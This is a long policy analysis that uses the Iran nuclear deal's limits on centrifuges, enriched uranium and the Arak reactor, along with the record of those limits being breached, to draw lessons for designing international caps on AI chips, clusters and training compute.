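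An older estimate suggests that new production could be much slower. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) estimated the center's output at a few to several hundred machines a year. If Iran had no centrifuges in reserve and could make 600 a year, a breakout from zero would take about 22 months. FDD (2026), a think tank critical of the deal, claims that the strikes lengthened Iran's path to a crude nuclear device from about six months to as much as two and a half years. Those figures include the time needed to build the device, so they aren't directly comparable with breakout times.

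The calculation therefore strongly supports limiting uninstalled centrifuges, but doesn't prove that Iran could break out in six months today. A deal can't remove Iran's knowledge, but it can require Iran to destroy the thousands of machines that a breakout also takes. The post recommends adding this requirement and restoring verification. Albright's institute also preferred destroying advanced centrifuges to storing them, while Levite proposed moving them and their production equipment to a third country.

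How complete that accounting has to be depends on the breakout time the deal aims for. Suppose Iran gave up all its installed centrifuges and enriched uranium but hid 1,000 machines of 6 SWU each. If it took a month to install them and could make no more, it would need about 12.5 months to produce enough uranium for one bomb. If it had no hidden machines but could make and install one cascade a month, it would need about 12 months. With both the hidden machines and the new production, it would need about eight months, so a deal aiming for a year would have to limit the two together.

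## Closing the plutonium route at Arak

Iran could have kept to every limit on centrifuges and enriched uranium and still made a bomb from plutonium, which needs no enrichment. It was building a reactor near the city of Arak that was well suited to producing plutonium. The interim accord of 2013 froze that project, and the final deal limited every stage between the reactor and a bomb.

### How the original reactor would have made plutonium

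When an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into uranium-239, which soon decays into plutonium-239. This happens in any reactor with uranium fuel, but the amount of plutonium depends on the design. Most reactors use water to slow neutrons, which helps sustain the chain reaction. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel must be enriched in uranium-235. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. Iran Watch's *Iran's IR-40 Reactor* points out that natural uranium is also better than enriched fuel for producing plutonium.

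The Arak reactor was originally designed to produce 40 megawatts of heat. Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues (2014), in *A Win-Win Solution For Iran's Arak Reactor*, calculated that it would produce 7.7 kg of plutonium a year if it ran at full power for 300 days. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for a first-generation bomb, so the reactor would have produced one bomb's worth about every twelve and a half months. Nuclear Engineering International gives a higher range of 8 to 12 kg a year. India's CIRUS reactor, also 40 megawatts, averaged about one bomb's worth a year between 1963 and 2010.

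The original core needed only 8.7 tonnes of natural uranium, about an eighth of what Heinonen estimated Iran's mills produced in a year. Each batch of fuel could have stayed in the reactor for about three and a half years. After three refuellings, the core and the cooling pool could together have held up to 50 kg of plutonium, enough for six bombs.

Most of this plutonium would not have been weapons-grade. Long irradiation turns some of the plutonium-239 into plutonium-240. The discharged fuel's plutonium would have been 21 percent plutonium-240, compared with less than 7 percent in weapons-grade material. But Ahmad and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy assessment that even a simple bomb made from such plutonium would reliably yield one or a few kilotons. Banning only weapons-grade plutonium would therefore have been too weak, and a redesign also had to reduce the amount of plutonium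 produced.

Used fuel is so radioactive that separating the plutonium requires a remotely operated chemical plant behind heavy shielding. Iran said it had no intention of building one. Ahmad and colleagues knew of no evidence that it was doing so, but they thought Iran could in theory build a small, crude plant in secret. The IAEA assumes a country would need one to three months to separate enough plutonium for a bomb.

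### Redesigning the reactor

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had offered in 2005 to help Iran obtain a reactor cooled by ordinary water instead. Iran refused to give up Arak, which Salehi described as a scientific and technological achievement, but he offered to redesign the reactor to produce less plutonium.

Algeria provided a precedent. In 1991 the United States discovered that China was building a heavy-water reactor there, and estimated that the reactor might produce 10 to 13 kg of plutonium a year. China replied that it would run at 15 megawatts on fuel enriched to 3 percent. The United States calculated that with those specifications the reactor would produce slightly less than 1 kg a year, and the dispute ended once the reactor was also due to come under IAEA inspection.

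Ahmad and colleagues proposed the same approach for Arak. Enriched fuel contains less uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, so less of it turns into plutonium. The reactor also wastes fewer neutrons, so it could make as many medical isotopes at lower power. The table compares their estimates with the design in the deal.

| Design | Fuel enrichment | Power | Plutonium a year | Years to produce 8 kg |
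|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Arak | Natural | 40 MW | 7.7 kg | 1 |
| Ahmad and colleagues' redesign | 5% | 20 MW | 0.72 kg | 11 |
| Ahmad and colleagues' redesign | 19.75% | 20 MW | 0.18 kg | 44 |
| Ordinary-water research reactor | 19.75% | 20 MW | 0.70 kg | 11 |
| Redesign in the deal | 3.67% | 20 MW | 1.1 kg | 7 |

Fuel enriched to 19.75 percent would have produced the least plutonium, but it would have given Iran a reason to resume enriching to that level, so Ahmad and colleagues preferred 5 percent fuel. The deal called for even lower enrichment, which let Iran make later fuel loads without exceeding its 3.67 percent limit.

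The last row of the table is based on the reactor design attached to Annex I of the deal. After 250 days, a full core would contain about 850 g of plutonium-239, or 78 percent of all the plutonium in it, so the total is about 1.1 kg per core load. The table assumes one load a year. If Iran had run the loads without a break, it would have produced 8 kg of plutonium in about five years.

The new core would hold only about 310 kg of uranium, but that was still one and a half times the limit on Iran's entire enriched-uranium stockpile. Iran could therefore have made a full load at home only under the exemption for fuel that is hard to turn back into UF6.

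### A limit at every stage

Annex I limited the reactor and also what Iran could do with its fuel afterwards.

| Stage | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel | Remove the original and fill its openings with concrete | Done by Implementation Day |
| Reactor power and fuel | At most 20 MW and 3.67 percent; no fuel for the old design | No end date given |
| Heavy water | Export anything above an estimated need of 130 tonnes, or 90 once the new reactor was commissioned | 15 years |
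| Used fuel from Arak | Send it abroad within a year, or when the recipient considered it safe to move | Life of the reactor |
| Reprocessing | None, including research, except to make medical and industrial isotopes | 15 years |
| Hot cells | Less than 6 cubic metres, unless the Joint Commission approved a larger one | 15 years |
| Plutonium metal | No production, purchase or shaping | 15 years |

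The enrichment limits worked together to lengthen a single breakout time. At Arak, completely blocking any one stage would have been enough, because making plutonium for a bomb requires both used reactor fuel and a plant to reprocess it. The limits on the other stages were backups in case one failed. Blocking one stage works only if there is no way around it, which may not be true of the routes to a capable AI model.

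Iran had to fill the reactor vessel, called the calandria, with concrete so that inspectors could confirm it would never work again. This was the easiest measure to verify, and the IAEA confirmed it on 16 January 2016, according to NTI's *Arak Nuclear Complex*. Iran later made an unconfirmed claim that it had bought spare tubes for the reactor, but Annex I did not require it to declare or surrender spare parts for the old design. With the tubes alone, Iran would still have lacked a vessel, natural-uranium fuel and a reprocessing plant.

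Ahmad and colleagues estimated that Iran would need a year or more to reverse the redesign and separate the plutonium, about the same as the deal's target for uranium. In their estimate, Iran would have to make about 2,700 natural-uranium fuel rods, load them, run the reactor at 40 megawatts for nine months, and then spend months more separating the plutonium. They expected inspectors to notice quickly. Their estimate assumed that Iran kept the original vessel, but under the deal it would probably have had to build another one too.

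The rule on used fuel let the recipient delay shipment beyond a year, until it considered the fuel safe to move. If Iran had shipped each load within a year of unloading it, the site would never have held more than about two loads, or 2.2 kg of plutonium. But fuel from ordinary power reactors usually cools for five years before shipment, and with a delay that long, Arak could have accumulated 6.5 to 8.7 kg, roughly enough for a bomb. A limit on the amount of used fuel at the site, in addition to the shipping deadline, would have prevented this.

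Iran's Bushehr power reactor was another source of plutonium. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that if it discharged a year's supply of fuel after only a few months of use, that fuel would contain about 50 kg of weapons-grade plutonium. Annex I requires Iran to send away Arak's used fuel, but says only that Iran "intends" to do the same for its other reactors. Russia had separately agreed to take back Bushehr's fuel, and inspectors visited every quarter. Until the fuel left, the deal's main limit on using it for a bomb was the ban on reprocessing.

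### The larger hot cells

A hot cell is a shielded room or box where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. A cell of 6 cubic metres is about the size of a cube 1.8 metres on each side. Smaller cells could not in practice be used to separate plutonium from reactor fuel, according to Albright and Stricker. Annex I also applied the 6-cubic-metre limit to interconnected cells, so Iran could not get around it by joining several small ones.

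Before Implementation Day, the Joint Commission let Iran keep 19 larger hot cells, which it used to make medical isotopes at three sites in Tehran and one in Karaj. Albright and Stricker warned that Iran could misuse them for secret plutonium separation, mostly on a small scale, and asked whether inspectors regularly visited all of them. They also reported that Iran was believed to want to use the exception as a precedent for more exceptions.

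Annex I allowed such approvals, so the exception didn't break the deal. It weakened the limits on reprocessing, but Iran would still have needed fuel to process in the cells. The Tehran research reactor could not have supplied much. Scaling down Ahmad and colleagues' figures for a similar but larger reactor suggests that the Tehran reactor's fuel would yield less than 0.2 kg of plutonium a year, so producing enough for one bomb would take more than 40 years. Inspectors would also have had to check that Iran didn't place natural uranium around the core to make more plutonium. Bushehr's fuel contained far more plutonium, but removing it would have alerted inspectors. The exception would have been safer if the parties had listed each large cell, its permitted use and how often the IAEA would inspect it.

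### Heavy water and the wording of a need

Annex I said that Iran's heavy water needs "are estimated to be" 130 tonnes and required Iran to make any excess available for export. The estimate also covered medical research and, "where appropriate", contingency stocks. Annex I did not use the phrase "no more than" for heavy water, as it did for the 300 kg stock of UF6.

The limit was generous, because the redesigned reactor would hold only 60 to 70 tonnes of heavy water and needed none until it was ready to start. Iranian officials said in 2003 that even the original reactor would need 80 to 90 tonnes at first and less than a tonne a year afterwards, according to NTI. The permitted stock could therefore have filled the original reactor with at least 40 tonnes to spare. The limit was too high to block the plutonium route by itself, so exceeding it slightly made little practical difference.

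The excesses were also predictable, because the deal did not limit production. Iran's heavy-water plant was expected to make 16 tonnes a year, but Albright and Stricker reported that it produced at an annual rate of more than 25 tonnes for several months after Implementation Day. Iran exceeded the 130-tonne limit in February 2016 and again that November, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Arak Heavy Water Nuclear Reactor*. In late 2019, after Iran had begun to abandon its commitments, the IAEA reported 131.5 tonnes, about 1 percent over the limit.

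To stay near the estimate, Iran had to sell the surplus or move it elsewhere. The Joint Commission let it store large amounts in Oman without a buyer, although the water remained under Iranian control. This is hard to reconcile with Annex I, which referred to delivering the excess to an "international buyer". Albright and Stricker called the arrangement a loophole that effectively let Iran exceed the limit. One reviewer of their report asked whether Iran might use the same argument to keep enriched uranium abroad.

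The United States bought 32 tonnes of heavy water in 2016 for about $8.6 million, and Russia bought about 38 tonnes, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The American purchase equalled more than a year's production, even at the higher rate. But Albright and Stricker objected that it disrupted an emerging North American supply chain and treated Iran as a legitimate nuclear supplier before it had shown that it would follow trade rules. They also expected the purchase to encourage further overproduction. The United States paid Iran about $270 a kilogram for a surplus that Iran could have avoided by slowing the plant.

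An estimated need can be easier to agree on than a cap, and exceeding it by half a tonne does not automatically put the whole deal at risk. But the parties can still argue about whether the need has grown, whether unsold stock abroad counts and when an excess becomes a violation. The estimate would also fall to 90 tonnes only once the new reactor started up, so every delay let Iran keep the higher allowance.

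A fixed cap could keep the flexibility by allowing a small, temporary excess. For example, Iran could own or control no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water anywhere in the world, with 30 days to correct an excess of up to 1 tonne. It would have to stop production whenever the stock reached the cap, whether or not it had a buyer. The reduction to 90 tonnes could take effect on a set date if the reactor was late.

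### The reactor's present state

Iran never started the redesigned reactor. It began testing the cooling circuits in March 2021 and had made dummy fuel assemblies by 2023, but full operation was delayed to 2026. Israel bombed the unfinished reactor, which contained no nuclear material, in June 2025. The Israeli military said it had aimed at the core seal, according to Dawn.

Israel also damaged the nearby heavy-water plant that month, and struck it again on 27 March 2026. Washington Examiner's *Key Iranian heavy water plant offline after IDF strike* (2026) reports Israel's claim that Iran had tried to rebuild it. Nuclear Engineering International says the March strike also put the reactor out of operation, but for that month IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports severe damage only to the heavy-water plant.

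Inspectors last visited the reactor on 14 May 2025. Iran was still keeping them out in November 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). The heavy-water stock has been uncertain for longer because Iran stopped allowing checks on it in February 2021 and removed the monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA says it cannot restore the lost record.

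The IAEA also cannot monitor the hot cells at the Tehran reactor and a nearby isotope plant, or research at a laboratory where Iran separated plutonium experimentally in the 1990s. It therefore cannot confirm whether Iran is doing any reprocessing. On 1–3 June 2026 it did inspect Bushehr, which is the more important source of plutonium while Arak is out of action.

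## Checking whether the limits cover for one another

Unlike the barriers at Arak, the enrichment limits depended on one another. A drafter can test how much a set of limits depends on each one by removing it and recalculating the breakout time with the others in place. If the breakout time barely changes, the remaining limits cover for the missing one.

### Removing one limit at a time

The table applies this test to the baseline of 11.4 months, with the same bomb size and the same tails.

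| Limit removed | What Iran could then have | Months to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,060 IR-1s and 203 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent | 11.4 |
| Stockpile | 10 tonnes of UF6 at 3.67 percent | 2.4 |
| Number of centrifuges | 19,000 IR-1s | 3.0 |
| Centrifuge model | 5,060 machines of 5 SWU a year | 2.3 |
| Enrichment level | 203 kg of uranium at 20 percent | 0.8 |
| No enrichment at Fordow | 1,044 more IR-1s | 9.4 |

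Ten tonnes of UF6 contains 6,760 kg of uranium, far more than Iran would need to skip the first step of enrichment. With more or better centrifuges, Iran would still have to do all 4,800 SWU, but it could do 19,000 or 25,300 SWU a year. With uranium enriched to 20 percent, it could finish in 13 days, even sooner than the table shows, by feeding in all 203 kg and discarding tails enriched to about 10 percent.

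Removing any one of the first four limits would therefore have cut the breakout time from one year to about three months or less, even if Iran had fully complied with the other three.

Published estimates support this. Lincy and Milhollin (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, calculated that 5,060 IR-1s would need a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium but only 2.9 months from an ample stock of low-enriched uranium. They assumed a smaller bomb and less productive centrifuges, differences that partly offset each other.

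The shortest results in the table are probably too short. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, warn that simple calculations seriously underestimate breakout time because Iran's cascades are far from ideal. Their calculator, adjusted using computer simulations, gives 12.4 months under the deal if Iran reinstalls only IR-1s. For the period just before the deal took effect, when Iran had more than 18,000 IR-1s and 14 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, it gives 2.2 months, while the baseline equations would give about three weeks. The table is therefore better for comparing the limits than for predicting how long a real breakout would take.

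Negotiators can still trade the limits against one another, but only up to a point. A former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration compares them to sliders in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Without a stockpile cap, Iran could have kept a breakout time of 12 months with about 990 IR-1s. But with 19,000 IR-1s, its breakout time would have been only 3.6 months even if it had given up all its enriched uranium.

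The stockpile and the enrichment level are linked closely enough to share one cap. On the baseline assumptions, 21 kg of uranium at 20 percent would save Iran as much enrichment work as the whole permitted stock at 3.67 percent. A draft could therefore cap the total enrichment work already done on the uranium, counting each kilogram at 20 percent as almost ten at 3.67 percent.

Slightly exceeding a limit would have shortened the breakout time much less than removing it. Ten percent more centrifuges would have shortened it by about a month, and 10 percent more uranium by about a week. In *If Time Runs Out Again* (July 2019), the think tank JINSA, a critic of the deal, judged that a growing stock of 3.67 percent uranium could by itself shorten the breakout time "steadily and significantly, but not precipitously".

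The test also makes some useful limits look unnecessary. Removing the Fordow rule shortens breakout time by only two months, but the rule mainly protected other governments' ability to stop a breakout by force. Removing the research limits changes nothing on the first day, but those limits delayed the better machines in the table's fourth row. Drafters should ask what each limit is for before they drop one that scores badly.

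### Measures that catch what others miss

Measures are redundant when one can succeed where another fails. The deal had some redundancy against covert enrichment plants, because Iran would have needed both uranium and centrifuges to run one. Inspectors tracked uranium from the ore mills and centrifuge rotors from the factory, so detecting the diversion of either could have exposed a covert plant.

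Suppose, using invented numbers, that four limits must all hold and each has a 95 percent chance of holding. If the chances are independent, all four hold only 81 percent of the time, and a fifth such limit would lower that figure by adding another way to fail. Now suppose two independent checks each have a 60 percent chance of detecting a covert plant. At least one succeeds 84 percent of the time, and a third independent check would raise that figure because it could catch a plant the other two missed.

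Iran's IR-2m centrifuges show why the second check mattered. According to Albright and Burkhard, the suspicion that Iran had built about 3,000 of them rests partly on the space it had prepared at Natanz for another 12 cascades. Nobody outside Iran established the true number. A rotor inventory that began in 2016 could have missed any machines Iran had already hidden, so inspectors would have had to detect the uranium going into those machines instead.

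The cap on Iran's declared uranium stockpile also slowed the covert route to a bomb. Albright and Burkhard estimate that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2ms could produce one bomb's worth in 3.1 months if Iran supplied it with enough low-enriched uranium. Tracking ore would not have revealed the hidden plant, because its uranium would have come from a declared enrichment plant. But the cap left Iran with only a fifth of the low-enriched uranium it needed. If the hidden plant used the permitted stock and made up the rest with natural uranium, the baseline equations give 5.3 months at 3.6 SWU per machine, compared with 1.1 months with ample low-enriched uranium.

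The checks can cover for one another only if they fail separately, but inspectors needed Iran's permission for all of them. A May report by the IAEA (2025) lists several checks from the deal, including continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges, daily access to Natanz and Fordow, and verification of mechanical tests. Iran could stop all of these with one decision, as it did in February 2021.

Other failures could also undermine every limit together, and more caps of the same kind would not protect against them. Sanctions relief was Iran's reward for the whole package, so losing it gave Iran a reason to abandon any part. A war could drive inspectors out of every site at once. If a bomb needs less uranium than assumed, the breakout time could be far too short even if Iran kept to every cap.

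### The order in which the limits fell

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran stayed within the main enrichment caps for almost 14 months. It then breached them one after another, beginning with the stockpile.

The stockpile cap was especially vulnerable because Iran needed a way to dispose of its surplus. On 3 May 2019, the United States threatened sanctions over the sales and exchanges Iran had used to do this, according to USIP's Iran Primer. Iran could still have diluted the surplus or slowed production. Instead, it quadrupled its production rate, according to the Primer's *Timeline*. On 1 July, inspectors measured 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, just over the limit of 202.8 kg.

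Estimates of the breakout time after that come from several sources. Albright and Stricker (2019), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*, estimated that the first breaches had shortened it by half a month by September. The Business Standard's *How close is Iran to producing a nuclear bomb?* described the reduction as slight after Fordow restarted. *Iran's Nuclear Progress* (2021), from USIP's Iran Primer, put the breakout time at about a month in late 2021. The table sets these and other estimates beside the main events.

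| Date | Event | Estimated breakout time | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | The United States leaves the deal | About 12 months | US officials' estimate for the deal |
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the stockpile cap, then the 3.67 percent ceiling | At least 12 months | The Iran Primer |
| September 2019 | Iran breaks the limits on centrifuge research | Half a month shorter, just before this step | Albright and Stricker |
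| November 2019 | Iran restarts enrichment at Fordow and exceeds 130 tonnes of heavy water | Slightly shorter than 12 months | The Business Standard |
| January 2020 | Iran renounces all remaining operational limits | 3.8 months in February | Albright and Burkhard |
| November 2020 | IR-2ms begin enriching uranium in the main Natanz plant | 3 to 4 months in September | The Iran Primer |
| January 2021 | Iran resumes enrichment to 20 percent | About 3 months in February | Levite |
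| February 2021 | Iran ends the deal's extra inspections | About 3 months | Levite |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 60 percent | About 1 month in November | The Iran Primer |

The large drop between November 2019 and February 2020 is partly due to a change of method. Albright and Burkhard assumed that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2m centrifuges, so their estimate of breakout time under the deal was only seven to eight months. Measured from that estimate, the breaches had cut breakout time by about half rather than two-thirds.

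The rest of the drop came mainly from growth in the stockpile, from 372 kg of uranium in November to 1,021 kg in February. About a quarter of the February total was enriched to no more than 2 percent, and most of the rest was probably near 4.5 percent. Albright and Burkhard calculate that raising the enrichment level from 3.5 to 4.5 percent can shorten a breakout by 15 to 20 percent. Iran had presented the higher enrichment level and the larger stock as separate steps, but each made the other more useful.

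Through the rest of 2020, the breakout estimates hardly changed even though the stock more than doubled, to 2,443 kg by November. Iran already had nearly enough low-enriched uranium for a first bomb, so the extra mainly shortened the time to a second and third. Anyone tracking only a single breakout figure would have missed this growth in the stockpile.

### Warning or piecemeal escalation

Because the limits were separate, inspectors could tell other governments which cap Iran had broken, when and by how much, well before it had enough material for a bomb. Iran also announced its main steps past the limits and initially kept the inspections in place. When it declared in January 2020 that its programme faced no "operational restrictions", inspectors were still visiting its enrichment plants every day.

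The steps were also reversible at first. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, said in July 2019 that Iran would reverse them if the European parties met their commitments. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* (February 2021) estimated that Iran could undo most of its breaches within three months. It could export or dilute the extra uranium and put the new centrifuges into storage.

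But the same separation let Iran escalate in steps that were each too small to force a response, as Hayden and colleagues had expected before the deal was finished. As late as February 2021 Iran was still running exactly the 5,060 IR-1s permitted at Natanz, but keeping to that cap had little value because it was also running 348 IR-2ms that the deal did not allow.

The breach of the stockpile cap was physically the start of a slow breakout. At full output, the permitted IR-1s could produce about 90 kg of low-enriched uranium a month. Each month of output stored above the cap would save exactly one month of work later, shortening the breakout time by a month. Iran could do most of the work openly, without announcing that it had decided to build a bomb and possibly before it had decided.

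The deal had no response suited to this. It divided Iran's obligations into many parts, but its main formal penalty was the return of all the UN sanctions together, and Iran had said it might answer that by abandoning all its commitments. Nobody succeeded in bringing the sanctions back until September 2025, more than six years after the first breach.

A draft could link smaller penalties to the breakout time as well as to each cap. The parties might recalculate the time every quarter and respond each time it fell below ten, eight or six months. On the baseline assumptions, 372 kg of uranium would have cut the breakout time to 9.5 months in November 2019, so the first response would have been due within about four months of the first breach. The draft would also need to say what Iran would regain by reversing a breach.

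Some breaches need a quicker response because Iran keeps the knowledge it gained even after reversing them. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* singled out enrichment to 60 percent and the wider use of advanced centrifuges. The Arms Control Association expected what Iran had learned by early 2021 to affect the one-year breakout time only slightly. US officials later judged that the breakout time would be less than a year even if Iran returned to the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The 2026 recalculation with faster installation and better centrifuges also suggests a shorter breakout time.

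### From lost monitoring to war

On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the checks specific to the nuclear deal and the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021) reported that Iran agreed to continue some of these checks for three months. Inspectors could still visit declared nuclear plants under Iran's basic safeguards agreement, but they gradually lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

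In June 2021, an explosion at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged one monitoring camera and destroyed another. Iran blamed Israel and then refused inspectors access. It later moved the workshop to Isfahan, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras from its nuclear sites. Iran reportedly allowed cameras to be reinstalled at some sites in May 2023, but this could not recover the missing production records.

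Meanwhile, the time needed to make enough enriched uranium for one bomb fell to about a week, according to a State Department official in March 2022. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still estimated it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* put it at zero after Iran accumulated 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That amount contained about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity, so zero is reasonable only if 60 percent uranium counts as bomb material without further enrichment.

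Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. The strikes destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. The IAEA had been inspecting Iranian sites almost daily before the attacks, but then stopped all inspections in Iran for safety reasons (IAEA, 2025).

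In early September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. UN sanctions came back later that month. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the European parties restored them because Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with inspectors or accounted for its uranium enriched to 60 percent. The sanctions were meant to restore compliance, but Iran responded by halting the Cairo agreement, which it declared over in November, and inspectors lost access as a result.

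The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war whose heaviest fighting wound down in April. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement. One option was to dilute it in Iran under IAEA supervision. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum finished, according to a Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian site Tabnak. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

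The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 lists 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent and 8,599.6 kg at lower levels. Inspectors can't verify where any of this uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* (Liechtenstein, 2025) reported that the 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025. If Iran still has all of the 60 percent material, it could enrich it further and make about ten bombs.

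The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the 60 percent uranium remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the country's enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Satellite images from February showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels where some of the material was stored, but not what the vehicles carried.

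During the period covered by the November report, Iran allowed inspectors into only the Bushehr power plant. Iran argues that the threat of further American attacks makes normal inspections impossible, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for strikes. The IAEA says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. That is not evidence of diversion, but the agency can rule out less the longer its inspectors are kept out.

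The centrifuge records and the uranium accounts were supposed to back each other up, but both are now missing, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable breakout time. US and Iranian officials say Iran has not resumed enrichment, but nobody outside Iran knows how many usable centrifuges it has. Iran Watch calculated that if Iran had made 10 percent more advanced machines than it installed between February 2021 and May 2025, it would have had more than 1,300 spares. At 4 SWU a year each, 1,300 running machines could enrich 60 percent uranium into enough for one bomb in about a week, and they would fit in a building smaller than an ice hockey rink.

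### Why the deal ended

Many of the deal's defenders blame the American withdrawal for Iran's breaches. Almendron's *The Failure of U.S. Maximum Pressure against Iran* describes the breaches, which cut the breakout time from a year to around three months, as a response to the renewed sanctions. The timing supports this view, since Iran kept within the main enrichment caps for more than a year after the United States left. Different limits on centrifuge numbers could not have made the United States stay.

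FDD's *Exploiting America's Declining Pressure* (2024) links the escalation instead to weaker American pressure after Joe Biden's election in November 2020. Iran did begin enriching to 60 percent while Biden's administration was negotiating a return to the deal. But it had already broken the stockpile, enrichment, research and Fordow limits during Trump's pressure campaign, and it resumed 20 percent enrichment before Biden took office. Iran passed the law requiring that step after the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Weaker US pressure may help explain how far Iran went, but not why it started breaking the limits.

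Other critics argue that the deal had serious faults even before 2018. Levite points out that inspectors never monitored the ban on weapons work and that the conversions of Fordow and Arak were incomplete. He also says the American withdrawal hardly excuses Iran's failures to declare nuclear material and give inspectors access, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty already required both. The limits on capacity were due to loosen from January 2026 in any case.

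These faults made the deal weaker and easier to reverse, but the American withdrawal better explains why it broke down when it did. The design still contributed, because it gave Iran a poor remedy if the other side left. Iran's remedy for losing the benefits was to stop observing the limits. IRNA (2019) reports that when Iran's security council ordered the first reductions in compliance in May 2019, it cited the clauses that let Iran stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned.

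The deal could instead have provided compensation first, perhaps from money held by a third country, and then allowed Iran to relax only specified caps. It could also have required inspections to continue for a fixed period after any party left. Iran could still have expelled the inspectors, but it could not have presented that as a permitted response to another party's breach.

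## Choosing units for limits on AI chips, clusters and training runs

The Iran deal limited several quantities at once because no single limit kept the breakout time at a year. A cap on AI compute could use at least six units. It could limit the number of chips a country holds, their combined performance, the number of chips in one cluster or the FLOP in a training run. It could also limit what a finished model can do, or who may store its weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model.

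The fullest proposal to combine such units comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the United States and China, open to other states, that would stop work towards such AI.

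The table pairs each unit with the Iranian limit it most resembles.

| AI unit | Closest Iranian limit | Strength of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Number of centrifuges | Strong: inspectors can count both, and both counts mislead once models differ |
| Chips weighted by performance | SWU rating | Strong: both turn different models into one rate of work |
| Chips per cluster | Permitted sites | Partial: Iran could have no centrifuges at other sites, but small clusters could be anywhere |
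| FLOP per training run | Enrichment level | Weak: inspectors can measure the level in the uranium, but can't read the FLOP from a finished model |
| Model capability | Enrichment level | Weak: closer in purpose, but it has no agreed scale |
| Stored model weights | Uranium stockpile | Weak: anyone who has the weights can copy them |

### Counting chips and weighting them

A cap on the number of chips a country or company holds limits its total computing capacity. New chips are fairly easy to count because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility.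 Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, some of which can also train models.

Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could identify the buildings for only 15 percent. Governments could do better, since they have legal powers and Epoch looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips would still be a problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, into China.

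A limit on the number of chips would also let an owner gain capacity by replacing old chips with faster ones, just as Iran could have by swapping its IR-1s for better centrifuges. The MIRI draft therefore measures capacity in H100-equivalents. It defines the unit using Total Processing Performance (TPP), which US export rules on chips also use. TPP is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. It does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

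### A rule for rating chips

The MIRI draft has a formula for rating chips but no test. The Joint Commission's procedure for rating centrifuges, in which Iran and the IAEA measured the same working cascade, suggests how one might work:

1. The manufacturer declares the chip's top speed in every number format it supports, along with its clock speed and power limit.
2. Inspectors from the treaty's technical body choose chips at random from factories and data centres.
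3. The manufacturer and the inspectors each run the same large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in AI training, in every format. They count only dense operations, because skipping zeros can double a chip's nominal speed.
4. They use the fastest settings the hardware allows.
5. The rating is the highest TPP in any format, divided by 15,840.
6. Inspectors repeat the test every year, and after any firmware update that raises a chip's speed or adds a format.

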